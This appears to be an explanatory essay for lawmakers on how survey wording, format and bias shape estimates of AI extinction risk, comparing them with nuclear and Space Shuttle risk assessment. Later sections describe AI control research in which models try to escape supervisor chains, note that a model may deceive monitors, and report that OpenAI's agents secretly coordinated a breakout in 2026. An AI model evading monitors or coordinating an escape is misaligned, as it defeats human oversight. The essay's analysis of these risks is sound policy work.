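Karger advises trying a decision with both figures to see whether it changes. Matt Clancy did this in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it helps someone cause a biological disaster. He treated the tournament's forecasts as the best available, and much of his answer depended on whether he used the experts' or the superforecasters'. Other decisions are less sensitive to that choice. When the institute asked participants how they would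 divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

A member could search for cruxes in her five minutes by asking a company's witness, "What would one of your models have to do in testing for you to double your estimate of the danger?" The witness can answer without revealing the estimate. The member can then ask whether any model has already done it, which perhaps only the company knows.

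## How the wording and format of the question change the number

Grace's surveys showed each AI researcher one of several versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. Every version concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they named different causes, and in 2023 one had a deadline. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference between the groups' answers comes from the wording or from chance.

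### Three versions of the extinction question

| Cause and deadline in the question | Survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

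The version about control had the higher median in both years, although it describes a narrower event. Any extinction caused by a failure to control AI is also an extinction caused by advances in AI, so the control version can't be more probable than the general one. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offered two possible explanations: chance, and the representativeness heuristic, which is the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a familiar picture.

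The 2023 survey repeated the result with more people, which made luck a less likely explanation. The standard error of the gap between two means measures how far luck alone typically moves it. For the general and control versions in 2023, the standard deviations reported by Grace and colleagues give a standard error of √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 percentage points. The actual gap was 3.2 points, and luck would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that luck would produce it about 8% of the time. For both years together, the chance of luck producing such gaps is about one in 600.

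Experts can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a test at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, and mentioning "human inability to control" AI may similarly give them a reason for extinction.

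The researchers may also have misread the control version, which is easy to take as asking how likely extinction is *if* people can't control AI. Someone who gives a 50% chance to losing control, and a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment if that happens, should answer 5%. If she read the question as conditional, she would answer 10% without making any error of logic. Grace tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which should catch some misreadings but probably not all.

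The doubled median overstates the effect of the wording, since the mean rose by only about a fifth. In 2023, about 51% of those asked about human inability to control AI gave at least 10%, compared with 41% of those who saw another version of the question. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as that share passes half.

Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by 1.8 points, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 9% of the time. If researchers took the deadline into account, the two means imply that they expect 89% of the risk to fall within a century, but many may have ignored it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where each person gave forecasts for three dates, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 150 times their median for 2030. People who see several dates together have to think about the difference,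 so a committee that cares about timing should ask about more than one date.

Format can matter as much as wording. Nearly all the 2023 respondents also divided 100% among five possible effects of machines that outperform people at everything, and the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. The mean for the general version of the direct question was 16.2%, even though it didn't tell people to assume that such machines would exist. When answers have to add up to 100%, raising the probability of disaster means lowering another, which may hold the number down. However, the means for the same two questions were less than two points apart in 2022, so the 2023 gap can't be used to convert one kind of answer into the other.

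Some changes in wording make no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for some respondents they added work on biased AI to the examples of such research. The two groups' answers differed by no more than chance could explain.

### Dates that differ by decades

Wording had a much larger effect on the dates the researchers predicted. Some predicted when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others predicted when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*.

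| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart, but the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases first probably leads people to give later dates. Some respondents to the occupation questions may also have been predicting when employers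 would actually replace their staff, although the instructions ruled that out.

The distinction between tasks and jobs affects forecasts of extinction, because many of them depend on when very capable AI arrives. Going by the 2023 dates, machines will probably be able to do every task before 2100, but probably not every job. A witness who is thinking of jobs will therefore allow less time for a disaster this century.

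The format of the date question also changed the answers. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Counting from 2023, the 50% point was 34 years away (2057) for the first group and 17 years away (2040) for the second. The published date of 2047 comes from giving both formats equal weight.

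Grace's earlier surveys had the same pattern. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences of its own, also asked some respondents for the probability by fixed dates and others for the dates when fixed probabilities would be reached. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. One plausible reason for the gap is that people asked for the chance by 2043 can express doubt with a low number, while people asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% must accept that it will get there.

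The format matters less for tracking how opinion changes. In 2022 the combined forecast was 37 years, and a year later even the format that produces longer forecasts gave 34, so researchers really had brought their dates forward. A committee that wants to know whether a company is becoming more worried should ask it the same question in the same words every year.

No one seems to have asked about extinction in both formats. If the pattern holds, asking "In what year will the chance of extinction reach 5%?" will make the danger look closer than asking "What is the chance of extinction by 2050?"

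### "2%" and "1 in 30 million"

The largest effect on record comes from a survey of 912 members of the public, all college graduates, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's experts gave similar figures, 6% and 3%.

The institute then tried another form of the question on people from the same sample. It showed them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming President of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents answered by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

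| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it's unclear which caused the drop. The format may have lowered the answers because people usually see percentages used for elections and rain, where figures below 5% are unusual, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. The examples may also have lowered them. The median for AI was only three times rarer than a baby becoming president, perhaps because people found the rarest example on the list and decided that extinction was rarer still. An experiment could separate the two effects by asking four groups for either percentages or "1 in X", with or without examples.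 As of 2025, Grace knew of no one who had replicated the effect.

The examples are also a poor guide to extinction, which happens to everyone or to no one. Death by lightning is rare only for a particular person. The chance that lightning will kill somebody in the United States this year is close to 100%, just as some baby will almost certainly grow up to be president. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues distinguish risks that analysts can count, such as an American's 1 in 8 million chance of dying in a flood in a given year, from unique events such as a war with North Korea, which have no set of past cases to count. Comparing extinction with lightning treats it as the first kind of risk.

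The tiny numbers are almost certainly too low. The tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100, or 1 in 25,000. The graduates' estimate of 1 in 15 million was 600 times smaller, even though it covered extinction from any cause. That doesn't make the 5% right, though. Someone whose answer can move by a factor of several hundred thousand probably didn't have a definite probability in mind.

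We don't know whether AI researchers' answers would shift as much. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could influence researchers to some extent, though researchers know more about the subject and are used to numbers. Grace doubts that researchers who wrote 5% meant a minuscule chance, since plenty of others wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were also failed attempts at tiny numbers. This is a good argument about what researchers meant when they answered in percentages, but we still don't know what they would have written if asked to complete "1 in".

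The test gives some support to Andrew Ng, who told the Senate that people asked about a very unlikely catastrophe tend to name too high a figure. It gives equal reason to doubt very low figures, since a list of rare events may have pushed those down.

### Splitting the risk into parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people give an event a higher total probability when they consider its causes separately. They asked Stanford students how likely it was that a recent death was due to various causes.

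| Cause of death | Judged as a single category | Total when judged in three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes (heart disease, cancer, other) | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes (accident, murder, other) | 32% | 53% |

The separate causes cover the same deaths as the whole category, so their probabilities should add up to the category's. Tversky and Koehler explain the mismatch by saying that naming a cause reminds people of it and makes it more vivid. Someone thinking about "unnatural causes", for example, may not think of murder.

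In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers left out several major reasons, people should have added the full probability of those reasons to "other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

Splitting a risk into steps that all have to happen, as in Ng's calculation, tends to lower the answer, because people overestimate the probability of a long chain of likely steps when they judge it as a whole. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets in 1973, most preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, rather than once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time (0.9⁷) and the second 50%.

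A sceptic can therefore honestly get a low figure by listing every step that has to go wrong, and a worried person can just as honestly get a high one by listing the different ways extinction could happen. Ng multiplied the probabilities of three steps in a single route to extinction, which lowered his figure, and left out the other routes.

### When 50% means "no idea"

In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin investigated why so many people answer 50% when a survey asks how likely something is. Many of them mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than a probability of 50%. People wrote 50 more often when they had to supply a number than when they could mark a printed scale from 0 to 100, perhaps because the scale made them think in numbers.

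A few people who answer 50% because they don't know can greatly raise the mean estimate for a rare event. If nine people believe a risk is 2% and a tenth has no idea and says 50%, the mean is 6.8%, while the median is still 2%. A witness who says "fifty-fifty" in a hearing may mean that she puts the risk at 50% or that she doesn't know. A committee member can find out which by asking whether she would be surprised to learn that the true figure was 5%.

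Rounding causes smaller errors. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari's *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) found that most answers to a large American survey of older people were multiples of five, with finer distinctions mainly near 0 and 100. The best-known estimates of the danger from AI are also multiples of five. Amodei said 25%, Musk 20%, and Hinton 10 to 20%. AI Impacts asked researchers for their "current best guesses", and people usually guess in round numbers.

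Rounding helps explain why the median in Grace's surveys rarely changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% both times. If nobody gives an answer between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% as long as more than half of respondents say 5% or more and fewer than half say 10% or more. Concern can therefore rise or fall a good deal without changing the median.

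Rounding can also hide or exaggerate small risks. Someone who believes the chance is 0.2% but feels she should give a whole number must choose between 0% and 1%, which is five times her estimate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) shows that rounding forecasts from a large tournament on world politics to match common verbal categories made them less accurate. The finer distinctions therefore carried information, which is a reason to allow exact answers. But those forecasts could soon be checked against events. No one has a comparable record on extinction, and a witness who says 6.3% may only be adding decimals to a guess.

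### Numbers already in the room

People who have just heard a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when it is irrelevant, an effect called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known experiment. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

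Experience offers limited protection against being swayed by an irrelevant number. For *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of three gave about five months on average, and those who rolled nine gave about eight.

Bernie Sanders did much the same in April 2026, when he read out Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% before asking his guests about it. Max Tegmark replied that his was "a lot higher than 20%". We can't tell from this whether Hinton's figure influenced him, and he had his own group's research to draw on. But a guest who arrived without an estimate would probably have given a number near Hinton's. A senator who wants an independent estimate should ask for it before mentioning anyone else's.

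That only partly solves the problem, because every witness has already heard Hinton's 10 to 20% and the surveys' 5%, which have been in the news for years. If four companies all gave figures between 5 and 20%, a committee should give their agreement less weight than if their experts had never seen the earlier estimates.

### What "unlikely" means

A witness who answers in words instead of numbers faces the same problems. In 1961 American military planners told President Kennedy that a proposed invasion of Cuba had "a fair chance" of success. The invasion failed within days, and the report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, later explained that the planners had expected readers to read the phrase as "not too good".

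In 1967, Lichtenstein and Robert Newman reported the numbers that 188 people had attached to common phrases for probability. "Fair chance" meant anything from 20% to 85%, and "unlikely" anything from 1% to 45%. If a company witness calls extinction unlikely, one committee member could therefore understand the risk to be tiny and another could think it is nearly even.

In Grace's surveys, "unlikely" covered 21 to 40% in a question about whether AI could suddenly speed up technological progress, but 10 to 40% in a question about whether AI systems would be able to explain their decisions. A researcher who thought something had a 15% chance would have had to call it "quite unlikely" in the first question and "unlikely" in the second.

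Vague words also let speakers reinterpret their forecasts afterwards. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* predicts that forecasters who said "fair chance" will remember having meant a low probability if the event didn't happen, and a high one if it did. They may do this honestly, because people are bad at recalling what they believed before they knew the outcome.

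Jacob Coxon's "more likely than not" is one of the few phrases for probability with a clear boundary, 50%, but it covers everything from just above that to near certainty.

### Menin's question in four forms

When Julie Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk, she didn't specify the event, the deadline or the format. Even if she had asked about the death of every human by the end of 2050, caused by AI systems from any developer, with laws and company practices unchanged, she could have put the question in at least four ways.

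| Format | What Menin could ask | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%?" | Higher, if the witness thinks the risk is well below 1% |
| Odds | "The chance is 1 in what? For comparison, a newborn American's chance of becoming president is about 1 in 10 million." | Lower, perhaps enormously |
| Separate causes | "How likely is it that everyone dies because people lose control of AI? Because someone uses AI to make a weapon? Because of AI in some other way?" | Higher |
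| Successive steps | "How likely is it that someone builds superintelligence in time? If they do, that people lose control of it? If that happens, that everyone is dead by the end of 2050?" | Lower |

Nobody has tested these forms on company witnesses, so the last column contains predictions. The prediction about separate causes has the most general research behind it. The prediction about odds is based on a single survey of the public, but the effect in that survey was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. A policy director probably falls between the college graduates and the AI researchers in how settled her views are.

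Asking for a percentage would make little difference to a witness who already believes the risk is, say, 5%. It would mostly affect people who think the risk is minute. They would tend to say 1%, because it feels very small and zero sounds reckless. People could also still answer "fifty-fifty" without having estimated anything, though mentioning the scale from 0 to 100 may help prevent this.

Asking about each cause separately would probably raise a witness's total. If she would answer 5% to the percentage form and reacted as the Stanford students did, her separate answers would add up to between 6.3% and 8.3%. The list has to keep "in some other way" because without it she might forget the causes not listed, as the mechanics did.

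Asked about each step in turn, the same witness might say 50%, 30% and 20%, which multiply to 3%. Part of the drop from 5% would be legitimate, because the steps describe only one route to extinction and she would have to add the probabilities of the others. The rest would suggest that she hadn't thought through the steps before. A member shouldn't keep adding steps to get a lower number.

Menin would learn most by asking the question in two forms that push the estimate in opposite directions, such as one that lists separate causes and one that lists successive steps, and then asking the witness to explain any difference. If the witness answered 8% and then 3%, the Council could reasonably treat her estimate as a few per cent. If she answered 8% and then one in a million, the Council would know that she had no settled estimate, even if she had given newspapers a figure. Hearings usually don't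 allow enough time for this, but it would work well in a letter. All the companies should get the same letter, because otherwise a difference between OpenAI's answer and Google's might come only from the wording of the question.

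## Whether lawmakers can use such a number: reactors, the Space Shuttle and AI

A witness who gives a probability of extinction has to rely on judgment, which is why the wording of the question can change her answer so much. Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of an accident from records of how often pumps, pipes and valves fail. How useful a figure for AI is to lawmakers depends largely on how much of it could be calculated in a similar way.

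### How engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor's core, and list the events that could start an accident. They estimate how often each event happens and which further failures would have to follow, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains. (The NRC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

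Suppose a pipe carrying cooling water breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. The yearly probability of core damage from this sequence is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Analysts repeat the calculation for fires, floods, power cuts and every other starting event they can think of, then add up the results.

The 1 in 100 for the cooling system also comes from a calculation. If the system needs both a pump that fails 6 times in 1,000 and a valve that fails 4 times in 1,000, it fails about 10 times in 1,000. Engineers can check these rates because plants have run and tested thousands of pumps and valves.

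If a reactor's cooling system fails once in 100 times, adding a second, identical system seems to cut the chance of losing both to 1 in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both systems, such as a flood, they fail together about once in 1,000 times. Analysts therefore look hard for shared causes, which were also a weak point in Andrew Ng's calculation for the Senate.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, collected the calculated accident rates for 61 American reactors. They ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, researchers who counted the world's actual accidents got higher rates, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Critics concluded that the calculated rates were too low. Siu and colleagues reply that counting accidents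 this way treats all reactors as identical and ignores the improvements made after each accident.

The American record is too short to show whether the calculated average is right. The country has had one such accident at a power plant of the current type, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. That is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 a year, a range that includes the calculated average. Even after decades of operation, the calculation rests mainly on knowledge of the parts. The NRC warned in an earlier study of five plants that results below 1 in 100,000 should be "viewed with caution", partly because analysts may have missed something.

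### The limits, and how regulators use them

In 1986 the NRC decided that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* gives the same 0.1% goal for cancer. Because these risks are hard to calculate, regulators mostly use simpler working limits. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, lists limits of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave.

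Stuart Russell told senators in 2023 that regulators had tightened the standard for a major core accident to once in ten million years. That is much stricter than the NRC's working limit, but it falls within the range that designers calculate for new reactors, which Siu and colleagues give as roughly 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million.

When the NRC judges a reactor, it considers safety margins and whether the plant has several independent layers of protection, as well as the number. It often gives more weight to a change in risk than to the total. An engineer who wants to alter a plant calculates the risk before and after with the same model, so many of the model's errors cancel out. An increase of less than one in a million a year counts as small.

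These calculations showed that losing all electrical power was a serious danger, so the NRC required plants to be able to survive a blackout. They also showed that some precautions against explosive gas did little good, so the NRC relaxed them. A licensing rule from March 2026 goes further and puts risk assessment at the centre of an application. The rule is optional, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, and applicants who choose it propose their own measures of risk.

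### Ten per cent over a century

Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction within a century can compare that figure with the reactor limits by converting it to a yearly risk. If the yearly risk *p* never changes, then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9, so *p* is about 1 in 950.

| Reactor limit | Yearly figure | How many times higher 1 in 950 is |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | About 10 |
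| Large early release at one reactor | 1 in 100,000 | About 100 |
| Sudden death of a nearby resident | About 1 in 2 million | About 2,100 |

The last limit assumes that an American's chance of dying in an accident is around 1 in 2,000 a year, and 0.1% of that is 1 in 2 million.

The first two comparisons are rough, because the limits apply to one reactor while the 10% covers every AI developer. If a hundred reactors each just met the limit for core damage, one of them would have such an accident about once a century, more often than once in 950 years. But such an accident can kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island. The comparison with a nearby resident is fairer, because both figures are one person's chance of being killed.

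All three comparisons depend on the risk being the same every year, which is unlikely. If the whole 10% fell in the decade when someone builds superintelligence, the yearly risk in that decade would be about 1 in 95. The limits are also meant for calculated figures, while the 10% is a judgment.

Even so, the table helps show which disagreements matter. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, a hundred times the limit for a nearby resident. Anyone who applied that limit to AI would find the risk too high using either the superforecasters' estimate or the experts' 3%, but within the limit using Ng's one in a billion a year.

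### What NASA's managers believed

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

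Estimates for the main engines varied at least as much.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The managers did not base their figure on the flight record. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or should be.

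Later flights supported the engineers' estimate. NASA flew the Shuttle another 110 times and lost one more, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of losing any Shuttle in 110 flights was about 1 in 900 by the managers' estimate and about two in three by the engineers'. The second figure doesn't account for the improvements NASA made after Challenger.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have given such a confident figure to reassure the government so that it kept paying, or may have believed it because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. A committee that gets a number from an AI company should ask who produced it and whether the researchers agree. It shouldn't assume that managers are always the optimists, since Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that senior people at AI companies are the more worried ones.

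The inquiry also showed how a run of successes can mislead people. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded rubber seals, once a third of the way to the point of failure. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning, and compared the reasoning to Russian roulette. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated the safe release of its earlier models as proof that a far more capable one would be safe.

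Feynman's criticism of the engine design applies even more directly to AI. Engineers usually test the materials, then the parts, and finally the whole engine, so they learn how each part fails. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, which made faults hard to trace. AI developers also train a whole model at once, and it has no parts comparable to pumps or valves whose failure rates they could measure beforehand. This is the main reason nobody can carry out a reactor-style risk assessment of a superintelligence.

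### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 some physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. People often credit Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, with putting the chance at three in a million.

That figure goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that three in a million was the most risk he would accept, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the estimate as less than three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied there was ever such a probability, because the calculations showed that the atmosphere could not ignite.

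If Buck was right, people have been quoting a limit as if it were an estimate. The "five per cent chance" remark that reached MPs in October could reflect the same confusion.

Whatever Compton said, the physicists had a theory. They compared the energy a reaction in the air would produce with the energy it would lose, and other physicists could check their calculations. Physicists could still make mistakes, and a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. No one has a comparable calculation for whether a superintelligence would obey people.

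### What AI developers offer instead

AI companies mostly describe risk in words or levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 rulebook for dangerous abilities, forbids releasing a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but gives no number for "sufficiently". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the top level, "Critical", for cybersecurity. Such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A legislator can learn from the level what the model can do, but not how likely anyone is to cause a disaster with it.

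A number for "catastrophic risk" might not help much either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes the term partly from California law, under which an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people can qualify. A lawmaker who read such a figure as the chance of extinction would greatly overestimate the danger.

AI companies have begun to promise safety cases, the structured arguments that operators of other dangerous technologies have to make. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to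 make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

A week later, Morgan Dwyer told the New York council that companies shouldn't train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can control it. Her employer had just said it was still working towards the closest equivalent to such a case.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes more concrete measures. The company has introduced safety cases. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

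An inspector could test that halt time, as a nuclear inspector tests a valve. But to calculate the risk of losing control, analysts would also need to know how often the monitors miss a problem and whether one fault could defeat several layers at once. A model that has learned to deceive one monitor may well deceive another that the company trained the same way.

Researchers have also proposed a safety case for models that might be misaligned, in which the developer argues that its controls would stop the model from causing harm even if it tried. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* noted in October 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a safety case.

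Outsiders are starting to check the companies' work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broad set of tests and works with many outside testers. This ranking grades how well a company looks for danger, so the top-ranked company could still be building the most dangerous system.

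### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues, from Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, want an estimate closer to the reactor engineers' figures. They define the Compton constant as the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. They study one plan for preventing this, in which a trusted AI system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still.

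In outline, they had AI models play games in which one tried to get past another, measured how the results changed with the models' general ability, and calculated the chance that every link in the chain would hold. With a fixed gap in ability between the first supervisor and the final system, the best chain succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and 9% in a simulated escape. (A judge who guesses wins the debating game half the time.)

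The calculation assumes that simple games resemble real supervision, that the trends continue for stronger systems, and that the links fail independently. The models misbehaved only because the researchers had told them to. Engels and colleagues give no value for the Compton constant, but hope that more realistic tests will provide one. When Tegmark told Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%", he cited a paper by his group. If he meant this one, it gives good reason to doubt a control method that companies hope to use, but it contains no calculation of his figure.

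Their most useful point for legislators may be that the danger can recur. If a new generation of AI appeared every year, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after about 69 years. A company that reported only the risk from its next model could truthfully give a low figure every time.

Others have multiplied probabilities without running experiments. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, using a chain of conditional probabilities, each uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The method resembles a reactor assessment, except that its inputs aren't based on a record of failures.

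### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore such figures. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Scientists have both for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate the energy of a large one. They have neither for extinction by AI, so the forecaster can rely only on her own judgment, which people might trust if she had a good forecasting record.

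Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no forecasting record could be good enough. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Under the Brier score, reliably showing that the first is better would take around a trillion forecasts. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers by a factor of thousands throughout her career without anybody noticing.

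Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom must give reasons the public can examine, and that a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% is not such a reason. Officials may not understand the numbers either. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and to reject limits on AI development.

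The argument about evidence is a very strong reason not to treat 3% or 10% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to reject limits. One reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also say such limits would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. The same reader asked why a policy must be worthwhile if the risk is negligible but need not be worthwhile if the risk is high.

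They argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people, whereas in nuclear power it falls on whoever wants to run the reactor. A forecast can't settle which rule should apply to AI. People will probably prefer the first if they think of AI as a kind of speech or software, and the second if they think of it as a hazardous facility.

Events since 2024 have weakened their claim that there is little evidence that could change a forecaster's mind. In 2026 OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated a breakout. This is little evidence of whether AI could kill everyone, but it is relevant to whether systems will evade control and whether developers will notice.

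### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of the numbers reply that every decision implies a probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose Britain could halve the yearly risk of extinction by spending £1 billion a year. If ministers value the lives of its 69 million people at £2 million each, as in the earlier example, the programme is worth its cost if the yearly risk exceeds about 1 in 69,000. Ministers who refuse are behaving as if the risk were lower, or as if the programme wouldn't work. The debate would improve if someone asked them which of these they believe.

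This shows that officials can't avoid the question, but not that a forecaster's answer is better than theirs. A rough range can still be enough for a decision. The superforecasters' figure of about 1 in 20,000 a year is more than three times the break-even point, and the AI experts' figure is higher still, so a minister who trusted either group would pay for the programme. If the programme cost £10 billion, the break-even point would be about 1 in 6,900, and the decision would depend on which group the minister trusted.

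Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that a policymaker needs to know how much a law would change the risk, while a single p(doom) already includes a guess about which laws will pass. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, but AI has no such baseline because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. The reader concluded that the probabilities were useless. That goes too far, because Paul Christiano gave separate figures for a world that makes realistic efforts to prevent a takeover and one that makes none, and the difference between them is what a legislator needs. This resembles the NRC's comparison of a plant before and after a change, except that Christiano's figures don't come from a tested model.

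### Making developers prove it

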